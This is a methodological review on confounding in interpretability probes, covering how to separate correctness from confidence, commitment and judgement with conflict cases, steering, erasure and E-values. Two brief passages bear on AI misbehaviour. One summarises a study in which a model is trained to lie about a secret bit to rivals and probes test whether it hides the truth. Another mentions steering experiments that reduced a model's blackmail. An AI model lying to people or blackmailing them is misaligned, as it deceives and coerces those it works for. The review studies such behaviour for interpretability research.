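Refusals can end up in the wrong but endorsed group if the researcher uses token probability to measure confidence. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) finds that models generate refusals as fluent, high-probability text. An automatic grader that only checks for the right answer will mark "I don't know" as wrong, and its high token probability will make the refusal look like a confident mistake. The paper uses a grader with three categories to keep refusals separate.

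Some confident mistakes may also be undetectable from the activations. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that labels describe the world, not what a model has learned. A model that never encountered the city of Bissau in training can't know that "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false. If a probe fails on such an item, that isn't evidence that it doesn't track the model's knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also wrote statements about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and found that probes with only two categories confidently label some of them true or false. These items are a useful additional test because a high probe score on them can't reflect a known fact.

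### Correctness probes that follow the model's judgement

Lu compared average activations for the four kinds of answer. Let the first sign in $\mu_{+-}$ show whether the answer is right and the second whether the model endorses it, so that $\mu_{+-}$ is the average for right but rejected answers. The judgement direction and the correctness direction are

$$w_{\text{judge}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_{++}-\mu_{+-}) + (\mu_{-+}-\mu_{--})\big]$$

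$$w_{\text{correct}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_{++}-\mu_{-+}) + (\mu_{+-}-\mu_{--})\big]$$

The first averages the effect of endorsement among right answers and among wrong ones. The second averages the effect of correctness among endorsed answers and among rejected ones. Their sum is $\mu_{++}-\mu_{--}$, the direction a researcher would get by comparing only right, endorsed answers with wrong, rejected ones, so it cannot separate the two properties.

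Without using the judgements, Lu also fitted an ordinary correctness probe, which is the average activation for all right answers minus the average for all wrong ones. Lu fitted each direction on one domain and tested it on conflict cases from the other. The AUROCs are averages over the middle and later layers.

| Model and transfer | Ordinary probe, for correctness | Correctness direction, for correctness | Judgement direction, for judgement |
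|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, maths to films | 0.278 | 0.300 | 0.750 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, films to maths | 0.347 | 0.368 | 0.670 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths to films | 0.206 | 0.222 | 0.823 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, films to maths | 0.433 | 0.434 | 0.572 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, maths to films | 0.279 | 0.286 | 0.708 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, films to maths | 0.212 | 0.215 | 0.781 |
| OLMo 3 7B, maths to films | 0.126 | 0.167 | 0.928 |
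| OLMo 3 7B, films to maths | 0.314 | 0.441 | 0.776 |

In all eight tests, the ordinary probe ranked answers that were wrong but endorsed above answers that were right but rejected, even though its training labels recorded only correctness. The other two directions showed the same pattern on inserted answers from MMLU (a multiple-choice knowledge test) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). In all 16 tests, the judgement direction scored above 0.5 and the correctness direction scored below it.

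It may seem odd that the correctness direction also fails, since its formula is meant to cancel the effect of judgement. Suppose correctness shifts the activations by $\pm a$ and endorsement shifts them by $\pm b$, where $a$ and $b$ are vectors. Then $w_{\text{correct}} = 2a$, and the average score of right but rejected answers minus that of wrong but endorsed ones is

$$2a \cdot (2a - 2b) = 4\lVert a\rVert^2 - 4\,a\cdot b$$

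If $a$ has length 1, $b$ has length 2 and the cosine between them is 0.6, the difference is 4 − 4.8 = −0.8. The direction gives the wrong ranking because it overlaps with a stronger judgement signal. Residual confounding could create this overlap. For example, among endorsed answers, the right ones may have a 98% probability of "Yes" and the wrong ones 75%, so part of $a$ would reflect confidence.

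When training and testing stayed within one domain, the one clear exception was Llama in mathematics, where the correctness direction had an AUROC of 0.693 on conflict cases from held-out questions. This is the study's best evidence of a correctness signal that judgement can't explain, but the signal did not transfer to films.

Lu also ran a regression on all four kinds of answer, comparing answers to the same question. After controlling for the yes-or-no judgement, every transferred direction still scored right answers somewhat higher, though the judgement always had the larger effect. The directions could be tracking correctness itself, or differences in confidence that a yes-or-no judgement doesn't capture.

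A probe can be useful without passing a conflict test. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) distinguishes features of the activations that relate only to uncertainty, only to wrong answers, or to both. Accuracy rose from 62% to 81% when just three features that relate to both were used to choose which 53% of the questions the model answered.

### Likelihood and length

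Lu checked whether average token log-probability or answer length could explain the gap between the last two columns of the table, the judgement direction's AUROC minus the correctness direction's. After a regression removed the part of each score that these two variables could predict, the gap remained positive in all eight tests, ranging from 0.180 to 0.751. It fell most in OLMo's films-to-maths test, from 0.334 to 0.180.

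In some conflict sets, the two kinds of case differed considerably in length. For Llama in mathematics, the combined length of question and answer differed by 1.2 standard deviations. Matching on length kept 468 of 1,273 cases and increased the gap from 0.138 to 0.415, so the length difference had masked part of the gap. Random directions and directions fitted to shuffled labels gave average gaps close to zero.

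These controls are good evidence that the judgement direction doesn't just measure likelihood or length. But Lu reports the adjusted results only as gaps, which could be positive even if the correctness direction rose above 0.5.

The likelihood figures also show a weakness in relying on one measure of confidence. On the film conflict cases, log-probability alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.546 to 0.692, depending on the model, so the right answers that the model rejected tended to have higher token probabilities than the wrong answers it endorsed. Even though correctness and judgement conflicted in these cases, a probe that tracked only token probability would have scored above 0.5 and appeared to detect correctness.

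### Bias from selecting on judgement

Lu's conflict cases are not typical answers. They exclude every question that a model got right or wrong in all eight attempts, so the most consistent mistakes are missing. The judgement thresholds removed more cases, leaving 362 of OLMo's 1,584 suitable pairs in mathematics. Lu therefore makes no claim about how often conflict occurs in ordinary use.

The thresholds don't seem to have created the main result. Lu repeated the analysis with thresholds from 0.5, which keeps every answer, to 0.8. The gap was positive in 228 of 280 combinations of layer and transfer at 0.5, compared with 252 at 0.7.

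Selecting on judgement can cause a subtler problem because judgement can be a collider. Stated confidence was one in the earlier example of a probe that detects only rare words. Suppose rare words also make the model less likely to endorse an answer, and that there are 100 answers of each type.

| | Endorsed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right, common words | 90 | 10 |
| Right, rare words | 60 | 40 |
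| Wrong, common words | 40 | 60 |
| Wrong, rare words | 10 | 90 |

The probe is again at chance across all 400 answers. Among the conflict cases, 40 of the 50 right but rejected answers contain rare words, compared with 10 of the 50 wrong but endorsed ones. The probe's AUROC on these cases is 0.80, although it does not detect correctness. If rare words made endorsement more likely instead, the AUROC would be 0.20, and the probe would seem to track the model's judgement.

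Requiring a good score on all answers would also catch this probe, but not every probe like it. A weighted sum of endorsement and rare words, with slightly more weight on rare words, has an AUROC of about 0.63 on all answers and 0.64 on the conflict cases. The researcher needs to compare the two kinds of conflict case on wording, topic and length, and match them where they differ. If a text-only classifier can still tell them apart, the probe may be using the same differences in the text.

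Assigning the conflict at random avoids this kind of selection. Random assignment is rarely possible for correctness, but it is for other properties a probe might track.

### When two properties are identical in the training data

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) sets up this conflict in a simple game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally but flip for a rival. The experimenter randomly chooses the recipient's role and the two letters that stand for 0 and 1, so a probe can't succeed by predicting a particular letter.

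On ally trials, the true bit always matches the model's prescribed answer, so a probe trained on these trials could be tracking either one. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing, and no adjustment can fix it. The partial correlation formula gives 0/0 when the label and its rival are identical. Binning and matching also fail, because no two ally trials have the same prescribed answer but different true bits.

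On rival trials, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the true bit, so the probe's two AUROCs must add up to one:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{true bit}}$$

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards for playing the game well, until it lied on every rival trial. A probe trained only on ally trials then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit, averaged over three training runs, which is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A new probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 for the true bit on the same activations, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

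The new probe was trained on 700 examples instead of roughly 350, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. The experiment therefore shows that a probe could still recover the true bit, but not how much of the improvement came from breaking the alias. The probe might also have found a copy of the bit from the prompt. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, and a probe on Gemma stayed at chance through layer 16 before reaching 1.000 in later layers. This makes copying a less likely explanation, although the model did not lie consistently in this version.

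High accuracy on held-out data doesn't rule out a confound if those data share it with the training data. In a related test on Llama 3.1 8B, two probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same set of rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

A researcher could create the same problem for a correctness probe by keeping only "clear" training examples, such as confident right answers and unconfident wrong ones. The labels for correctness and confidence would then be identical. Adding examples where the two disagree can lead the fitting procedure to favor one over the other, but only if there are enough of them to affect the fit.

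An earlier study varied the strength of the correlation. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, trained text classifiers on data in which a concept never varied, so that their representations should not contain it. For example, a classifier learned to detect contradictions from sentences without negation words. The researchers then trained probes for the missing concept on datasets with different values of

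$$\kappa = \frac{\text{items on which the two labels agree}}{\text{all items}}$$

At $\kappa = 0.5$, the labels were uncorrelated and the probe's accuracy was about 50%, as it should be. Accuracy rose with $\kappa$ because the probe was detecting contradiction instead of negation. Kumar and colleagues also proved that a probe can give weight to the correlated property even when the concept alone is enough for perfect accuracy.

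Balancing worked in that experiment because both labels were binary and known. Confidence is continuous, so equal numbers of the four kinds of answer still leave an AUROC of 0.62 in the running example.

### Confidence or commitment?

Lu asks the model whether it believes its answer, but the reply might reflect the model's willingness to stand by the answer more than its estimate of whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this by having models answer questions and rate their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The models gave their ratings before they were told about this choice.

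For each measure of confidence, Kumaran compared two AUROCs on the same answers:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

In four models that did not write out their reasoning, tested on two datasets, the median difference was 0.13 for stated confidence and 0.02 for token probability. In four reasoning models, stated confidence predicted abstention better than correctness in 15 of 16 tests.

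A model that abstains whenever its stated confidence falls below a threshold would produce such a difference even if the rating only estimated correctness. To examine this, Kumaran removed the part of the rating that token probability could predict. In the non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). This supports a separate commitment component if token probability captures most of the ratings' information about correctness. That assumption is doubtful for the reasoning models, where stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of seven comparisons.

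Probes showed a similar split. Just after Gemma 4 31B answered, and before the later choice appeared, a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would abstain. A correctness probe at the same position reached only 0.66. The two probe directions were almost perpendicular (cosine −0.01). *Not One Belief* also reports that in dialogues with Qwen 2.5 7B, the output of a fixed probe changes with the answer the model keeps.

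Lu acknowledges that the judgement direction may reflect commitment, so conflict cases based on stated confidence may test correctness against commitment, while those based on token probability test it against a different property. To rule out confidence in general, a researcher should build a conflict set for each measure of confidence and check that the probe's AUROC is above 0.5 on both.

### How many conflict cases are enough?

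If a test has $n_1$ right but rejected answers and $n_2$ wrong but endorsed ones, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_2+1}{12\,n_1 n_2}}$$

With $n$ cases of each kind, this is about $1/\sqrt{6n}$. For an 80% chance of detecting a true AUROC of 0.55 at the 5% significance level, the difference of 0.05 must be 2.8 standard errors. Then

$$n = \frac{2.8^2}{6 \times 0.05^2} \approx 523$$

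The researcher needs about 1,050 conflict cases in total. If these make up 5% of answers, the researcher has to sample about 21,000 answers, and far more if the split is uneven.

| True AUROC | Conflict cases, even split | Sampled answers, even split | Sampled answers, 90:10 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1,050 | 21,000 | 58,000 |
| 0.60 | 260 | 5,200 | 14,500 |
| 0.65 | 120 | 2,300 | 6,500 |

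Lu's smallest set from the two main domains had 133 cases of one kind and 116 of the other, for a standard error of about 0.04. It was too small to reliably detect an AUROC of 0.55, but large enough to detect the much bigger effects in that study. One of the multiple-choice sets had 857 wrong but endorsed answers, but its standard error was about 0.14 because it had only four right but rejected ones.

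These figures assume independent answers, but answers to the same question tend to resemble each other, so sampling more questions is usually better than sampling more answers per question. The researcher should calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, as Lu did, instead of individual answers.

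## Change confidence inside the model

Conflict cases still depend on sorting answers by a measure of confidence. A researcher can avoid this by changing the model's confidence in an answer while keeping the answer, and therefore its correctness, fixed. If the probe score then changes, the probe is responding to confidence or to something else the intervention altered.

### Steering, patching and erasing

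Let $h$ be the activations at one layer and token. Steering adds a vector $v$ to them, patching replaces them with activations from another run of the model, and erasing removes the part that lies along a direction:

$$h_{\text{steer}} = h + \alpha v, \qquad h_{\text{patch}} = h_{\text{other}}, \qquad h_{\text{erase}} = h - (\hat v \cdot h)\,\hat v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength and $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length 1. A confidence vector is usually the average activation on high-confidence answers minus the average on low-confidence ones. A patch might copy activations from a high-confidence correct answer to a low-confidence correct answer, much as Kumaran and colleagues swapped activations at the newline.

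Steering tests whether a direction can change an outcome, while erasing tests whether the model depends on that direction, and the results can differ. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a critical review of evidence for pleasure-like states in language models, describes a study by Gilg and colleagues of a direction related to preferences. Steering along it changed which tasks a model chose, but erasing it left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged.

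If the probe reads the same layer and token that the researcher steers, its score before the final $\sigma$ changes by exactly $\alpha\, w \cdot v$, where $w$ is the probe's weight vector. The researcher could calculate this change without running the model. To learn how the model responds, the researcher should steer at one token and read the probe at a later one.

### The double test

A full test takes two measurements under each of two interventions, which gives four results. If the probe tracks correctness and not confidence, they should be as follows.

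| Intervention | Stated confidence | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Raise confidence, keep the answer | Rises | Stays the same |
| Make a wrong answer right, keep confidence the same | Stays the same | Rises |

The stated-confidence column checks that the interventions worked. If steering doesn't change stated confidence, an unchanged probe score tells us nothing.

A researcher can change whether a given answer is correct by changing the question, but not by steering the model, because correctness also depends on the world. For example, "Canberra" is right if the question asks for Australia's capital and wrong if it asks for the largest city. The researcher then has to find pairs of questions on which the model is equally confident, which again requires measuring confidence well. Raising confidence on a fixed answer avoids that problem, because the researcher only has to check that confidence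 rose.

The running example shows why the test needs both interventions. The table gives the change in a standardised probe score, assuming that any extra link between the probe and the label comes from correctness itself.

| What the probe reads | Confidence up by one standard deviation, same correctness | Correctness up by one standard deviation, same confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 0.8 | 0 |
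| Confidence and some correctness (partial correlation of 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Correctness only | 0 | Above 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Raising confidence gives the same result for the first two probes, even though one of them carries extra information. So if a probe responds to confidence, the semantic claim that it reads correctness and not confidence is false, but the predictive claim could still be true. If neither intervention changes the score, the probe may read something else, such as topic, or the interventions may not have changed the activations it depends on.

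A crossed result, where each of two interventions does more damage on a different measure, also rules out the possibility that one was just stronger. A stronger intervention would have done more damage on both measures. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compares changes to the direction of activation vectors with equally large changes to their length. Changing the length lowered accuracy on subject-verb agreement by 20.4%, compared with 1.6% for changing the direction. But changing the direction damaged the model's general text prediction up to 42 times as much as changing the length did.

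### Confidence and commitment in reasoning models

Cheng and colleagues, whose position control appeared earlier, also compared their confidence direction with a commitment direction, which is the average activation at a model's final answer proposal minus the average at earlier proposals. They steered the model up and down along each direction and measured the probability that the next word would begin a backtrack, such as "Wait", and the model's stated confidence from 0 to 9. The table's four cells show the difference between steering up and steering down for each direction and measure.

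| Model | Backtracking, commitment direction | Backtracking, confidence direction | Stated confidence, commitment direction | Stated confidence, confidence direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.556 | 0.585 | 1.08 | 4.72 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.641 | 0.645 | 1.22 | 4.29 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.814 | 0.744 | 0.56 | 6.09 |

The confidence direction strongly changed both outcomes, while the commitment direction mainly changed backtracking. This suggests that the two directions represent different variables. One plausible explanation is that confidence influences the decision to backtrack, while the commitment direction acts closer to the choice of words. When the researchers translated the commitment direction into tokens, its negative end included "However" and "But".

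The comparison of stated confidence gives the confidence direction an advantage, because the researchers fitted that direction at the end of the prompt asking for confidence, but fitted the commitment direction at the end of the answer proposal. This advantage doesn't explain the confidence direction's wider effect, because that direction also changed backtracking at the answer proposal, where it had not been fitted.

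Steering also doesn't show how much a model ordinarily uses a direction. In the DeepSeek model, steering along the confidence direction changed the model's tendency to backtrack, but the activations' position along that direction did not correlate with whether the model committed to its answer. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

### The value axis

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction that represents whether a model is on course to achieve its goal. They built it for Qwen3-8B from 300 conversations about a guessing game. In the game, a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's turns in Qwen's style, so the researchers could decide when the player discovered the criterion.

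They then took the first paragraph written after the discovery and split it at the token that met the criterion. For the rewrite "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", the split is at the dash. The value axis is the average difference between the activations on either side:

$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}}\left(\bar h^{\,c}_{\text{after}} - \bar h^{\,c}_{\text{before}}\right)$$

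where $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of conversations. To score other text, they averaged the cosine between the axis and the activations at each token.

On 25 new criteria, the axis separated tokens before the split from those after it with an AUROC above 0.95. But the "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph, in both the training and test data, so some of that separation could come from position. Repeating the test on paragraphs that never meet the criterion, split at similar places, would show how much.

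**Stated confidence.** The researchers had Qwen attempt 455 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, then asked whether it thought its answer was correct. The axis score was higher for the reply "yes" than for "no". When they asked whether the answer was incorrect, "no" scored higher, so the axis does not simply detect agreement. The score just before the reply also distinguished confident from unconfident cases, with an AUROC above 0.75.

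**Backtracking.** They also generated ten attempts at each problem. Of the 4,550 attempts, 1,584 contained at least one backtracking phrase. These attempts had lower scores on average, and the score dropped sharply just before the model backtracked. That drop is hard to attribute to position, since position only increases as the model writes.

Attempts that backtrack tend to be longer, so the researchers compared scores within bands of 500 tokens, using only attempts long enough to reach each band. The first band contained all 1,584 attempts with backtracking and 2,966 without. The band from 5,500 to 6,000 tokens contained 458 with backtracking and 305 without.

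The bands mainly control for position, although Jiang and colleagues describe this as controlling for length. About 29% of the attempts with backtracking reached the last band, compared with 10% of the others, so attempts in the early bands still differed in final length. Difficulty could also vary within a band, and harder problems may cause both lower confidence and more backtracking. Comparing attempts at the same problem would control for difficulty, and ten attempts per problem would make that possible.

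On 225 programming problems, correct solutions generally scored higher on the axis than corrupted versions. The standardised difference was 1.05 for programs with shuffled lines and 0.69 for programs whose variables had been renamed to single letters, but it was smaller for ordinary bugs. Renaming variables doesn't necessarily break a program, so the larger difference for renaming than for real bugs suggests that the axis does not track correctness itself. It could track confidence or how familiar the code looks.

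**Steering.** The researchers then added the axis to the activations at layer 21. Steering up made Qwen more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether a partial solution would succeed, and less likely to when they inverted the question. It also reduced backtracking and produced shorter code with fewer comments. Steering down had the opposite effects. Steering at several later layers gave similar results. General damage to the model would not easily explain opposite effects from opposite directions, so this is good evidence that the axis influences how the model proceeds.

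### Is value different from confidence?

Jiang and colleagues define value as the likelihood that the model's current strategy will achieve its goals. On a mathematics problem, the goal is a correct answer, so value is almost the same as confidence in eventually being correct. The AIME experiments can't separate the two because value and stated confidence always change together. They could be one variable, or value could be a cause of confidence.

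The researchers interpret the axis as an estimate of expected success that influences the model's confidence in continuing. They do not claim to have found something beyond confidence, and suggest that previously found confidence representations could be components of a more general value direction. They do distinguish value from token probability, which describes the next words and not whether the whole attempt will succeed. They also warn that they studied mainly one small model, and that an axis built from a single artificial game may include features specific to that game.

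They separate value most clearly from desirability. They trained 50 copies of Qwen to choose a particular word from a list. The preferred word then had the highest value-axis score among the options in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. In a smaller comparison of ten copies, this rate rose from 24.1% to 35.9% when the word was in the model's reply, but only from 19.3% to 20.2% when it was in the user's prompt. A second direction, built by comparing paragraphs before and after positive feedback, showed an increase in both places. Steering an option in the prompt along this second direction raised how often the model chose it from 37.7% to 44.1%, but steering along the value axis did not. The value axis therefore seems to relate to the model's own course of action, which fits confidence as well as it fits value.

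To separate value from confidence, a researcher could ask the model to give a wrong answer on purpose, as Jayabahu's game required on rival trials. A model that was sure its answer was wrong would be succeeding at its goal with low confidence that the answer was right. The value axis should then give a high reading and a confidence probe a low one.

Williams raises a similar problem about valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state. Han and colleagues trained a model to navigate a maze and found a direction they called a functional welfare axis. Steering along it changed the model's backtracking, stated confidence, refusals and emotional tone. Williams argues that expected success and valence often diverge in people, who may feel anxious as a goal gets closer or follow a chess game without much feeling. The review mentions the value axis as a similar state. The effects on backtracking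 and stated confidence are therefore compatible with "value", "confidence" or "welfare". Deciding between these labels requires tests whose expected results differ depending on which one is right.

### Does confidence drive behaviour?

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence affects a model's decision to abstain. They first recorded confidence on multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain, then added that option. For GPT-4o, confidence had about ten times as large an effect on abstention as question difficulty or any other predictor.

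They then steered Gemma 3 27B with a vector built by comparing 25 high-confidence trials with 25 low-confidence ones, all answered correctly. On 500 other questions, the abstention rate ranged from 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

The result is less direct than it looks because the vector may partly represent a preference for answering. The researchers selected trials by how far the calibrated probability of the top answer exceeded that of abstaining, so the high-confidence trials had a lower probability of abstaining (0.12 compared with 0.27). The same issue affects their mediation analysis, which attributes 67.1% of the steering effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining towards the answers. That shift includes the change in the probability of abstaining, which is close to the outcome itself.

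A later study by Kumaran addresses much of this concern. Kumaran derived a direction specific to stated confidence from activations that Gemma 4 produced before it was offered the chance to abstain, and steering along this direction still changed abstention. Together, the studies are good evidence that models use something closely related to confidence when deciding whether to answer.

Kumaran and colleagues also looked for a correctness signal beyond confidence. Activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for calibrated confidence. The part of this signal that the two confidence measures did not explain predicted abstention with an AUROC of only 0.51, close to chance, so the model's decisions to abstain in this task showed almost no sign of a separate correctness signal.

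### Steering while the text stays the same

Steering often changes what a model writes, and the new text can then affect everything that follows. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, avoided this in a study of whether positive and negative internal states influence choices. The model first described two meaningless "zones" without any steering. The researchers then made the model process the same text again, steering only during the passages about one zone, $S$, and not during those about the other, $U$. They turned steering off before asking the model to choose a zone, and measured

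$$\Delta m = \left[\log p_S - \log p_U\right]_{\text{steered}} - \left[\log p_S - \log p_U\right]_{\text{unsteered}}$$

The text was identical in both conditions, so only the stored results of processing it could differ. Positive steering made zone $S$ more attractive in five of the seven models.

Several controls make this result convincing. Asking which zone the model would avoid reversed the effect. With both versions of the question combined, the valence vector had a larger effect than the strongest of 24 random vectors in all seven models. In the five models with a clear effect, it also had a larger effect than vectors for unrelated contrasts, such as indoor and outdoor. Most models could still repeat the earlier passages accurately, although two did worse at high steering strengths, so steering had not generally destroyed their memory of the text.

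Even so, the steered state may not belong to the model. Steering passages about visits by a person called Maya changed the model's own choice by about the same amount. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the model mainly treats the valence as a property of the zone.

This design would suit a correctness probe. The researcher could keep a question and answer fixed, steer confidence only while the model processes the answer, and read the probe at a later token with steering off. The activations the probe reads would not include the steering vector, so any change in the score would have to come from the model's own processing.

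### Vectors that carry a second property

Interventions can be confounded too. Suppose confidence shifts the activations by $c$ and being right shifts them by $k$. If 80% of high-confidence answers are right and 20% of low-confidence ones are, the difference between the two averages is

$$v = c + (0.8 - 0.2)\,k = c + 0.6\,k$$

Adding this "confidence" vector also adds 60% of the correctness signal. The output of a probe that tracks only correctness would then change, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the probe tracks confidence.

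Fitting the vector only on right answers removes the second term, as in the abstention experiment. Another option is to use the same questions in both groups. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* presents each question under 11 prompts that call for different levels of confidence. This holds the question fixed, but the resulting vector could capture obedience to the prompt or a confident tone. A researcher who already has a correctness direction $k$ can also subtract the overlap:

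$$v_\perp = v - \frac{v \cdot k}{\lVert k \rVert^2}\,k$$

However, $k$ may contain confidence for the same reason that $v$ contains correctness, and later layers can turn perpendicular inputs into related outputs. The researcher should therefore check the vector's effects as well as its angle.

*Unsure but Certain* (2026) shows that steering along a direction that predicts correctness can change a model's confidence instead. In diffusion language models, steering along such a direction lowered the log-probability of the answer the model had chosen by 0.0016 per unit of steering, but had no detectable effect on the log-probability of the right answer (+0.0002, p = 0.60).

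### Steps that damage the model

Pushing a model's activations far enough in any direction can disrupt the model. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) studies models deliberately damaged, or lesioned, so that their output resembles the speech of people with aphasia. Pushing the activations along a lesion's direction undid the lesion in 95% of cases, but pushes of the same size in random directions did so in 91%. Without that comparison, the 95% would have looked like strong evidence that the lesion's specific direction mattered.

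The basic control is therefore to steer along random directions of the same length. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), steering along a learned correctness direction significantly changed accuracy on 617 questions, while a random direction changed it by −0.8 percentage points (p = 0.81) and a perpendicular one by −0.3 (p = 0.92). This makes general damage to the model an unlikely explanation. But the study graded answers by how many words they shared with right and wrong reference answers, so steering could have changed the wording as well as the facts.

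Random directions may also be too weak a control, because models can be much less sensitive to them than to meaningful ones. The unrelated concepts that Berg and Kaiser use are a stricter control. Changes that start at the same size can grow by different amounts in later layers. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, two changes of size 5 at layer 8 had grown to 35.9 and 12.7 by layer 15.

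It also helps to steer in both directions, use several strengths and test an unrelated ability. If both directions have the same effect, the intervention is probably not moving the model along the intended scale. Williams cites an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which steering towards happiness and towards sadness both reduced blackmail, so the difference between positive and negative emotion could not explain the result.

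### What erasing removes and what it leaves

Erasing the confidence direction can remove too much. If the confidence and correctness directions have a cosine of 0.6, erasing confidence shrinks the gap between right and wrong answers along the correctness direction by 0.6², or 36%. A correctness probe would lose part of its signal, even though it was not designed to read confidence.

Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, ran into this problem when they erased emotion directions from two small Qwen models. On a set of tweets, this lowered the smaller model's accuracy at classifying sentiment by 9.33 percentage points, compared with 0.78 for random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. But the emotion subspace held much more of the activation, so erasing it was a larger intervention. The researchers therefore removed only a fraction $\beta$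 of it:

$$h' = h - \beta\, Q Q^{\top} h$$

where the columns of $Q$ span the emotion subspace. They chose $\beta$ separately for each text so that the change was as large as the random one. The extra loss of accuracy was then 2.39 points for the smaller model and 1.10 for the larger. On a second dataset, no effect remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

Matching the size did not make the effect specific to emotion, because the emotion subspace contained more than half of the squared length of the sentiment direction on the tweets. Erasing emotion also erased much of that direction, so Khan and colleagues do not claim to have found a mechanism unique to emotion. The equivalent check for a correctness probe is to report how much of the correctness direction lies inside the erased confidence subspace.

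Erasing can also remove too little. Suppose confident answers have activations of (1, 2) or (1, −2), and unconfident answers have (0, 1) or (0, −1), with both values equally common in each group. Erasing the first entry leaves ±2 for confident answers and ±1 for unconfident ones. Both groups now average zero, and a linear probe for confidence has an AUROC of 0.5. But the absolute value of the second entry still separates the groups perfectly, and later layers could use it.

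If a correctness probe still works after this kind of erasure, the remaining signal could be confidence in a nonlinear form. To test this, the researcher should train a flexible classifier, such as a small neural network, to predict confidence from the erased activations of new questions. The researcher should also check later layers, because the model may recover confidence from tokens left intact.

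## Calculate how strong the leftover confounding would have to be, and report the result

Researchers can't prove that their controls have removed all confounding. But they can calculate how strong the leftover confounding would have to be to explain away the finding, and then argue about whether confounding that strong exists. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis.

### Cornfield and the unknown factor X

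In the 1950s, critics of the link between smoking and lung cancer suggested that some unmeasured characteristic, X, might cause the disease and also be more common among smokers. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, describes this as the hardest objection that Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues faced. In *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959), they calculated what X would have to be like to explain the link. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, and heavy smokers about 60 times.

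Suppose smoking is harmless, X multiplies the risk by $k$, and a share $p_1$ of smokers and $p_0$ of non-smokers have it. The observed risk ratio is then

$$RR = \frac{1+p_1(k-1)}{1+p_0(k-1)} \le \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

X would therefore have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 5% of non-smokers and 60% of smokers had X, it would also have to multiply the risk by about 54. X could explain the figure for heavy smokers only if at most 1.7% of non-smokers had it, and nobody could suggest a characteristic that met these conditions.

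### The E-value

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, turned this kind of argument into a single number. Suppose an unmeasured confounder $U$ multiplies the chance of a right answer by at most $R_L$ among answers with the same probe score. Suppose also that any given level of $U$ is at most $R_P$ times as common among high-scoring answers as among low-scoring ones. Then $U$ can inflate the observed risk ratio by at most

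$$B = \frac{R_L R_P}{R_L + R_P - 1}$$

The E-value is the value that $R_L$ and $R_P$ must both reach for $B$ to equal the observed risk ratio:

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

In the earlier table of 200 answers, 68% of those with high probe scores were right, compared with 32% of those with low scores. The risk ratio is 2.125, so the E-value is 3.7. At either level of the probe score, high-confidence answers were four times as likely to be right as low-confidence ones. High confidence was also four times as common among high-scoring answers as among low-scoring ones. Both ratios exceed 3.7, so confidence is strong enough to explain the association between probe score and correctness.

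The E-value requires no assumptions about the number or distribution of confounders. It describes a worst case, so a confounder as strong as the E-value could explain the finding but wouldn't necessarily do so. A lower p-value doesn't necessarily mean a higher E-value. VanderWeele and Ding compare two studies of breastfeeding, in which the association with childhood leukaemia had a p-value below 0.001 but an E-value of only 1.8, while the association with ovarian cancer had a p-value of 0.006 and an E-value of 3.4. For smoking and lung cancer deaths in one large cohort, the E-value was 20.9.

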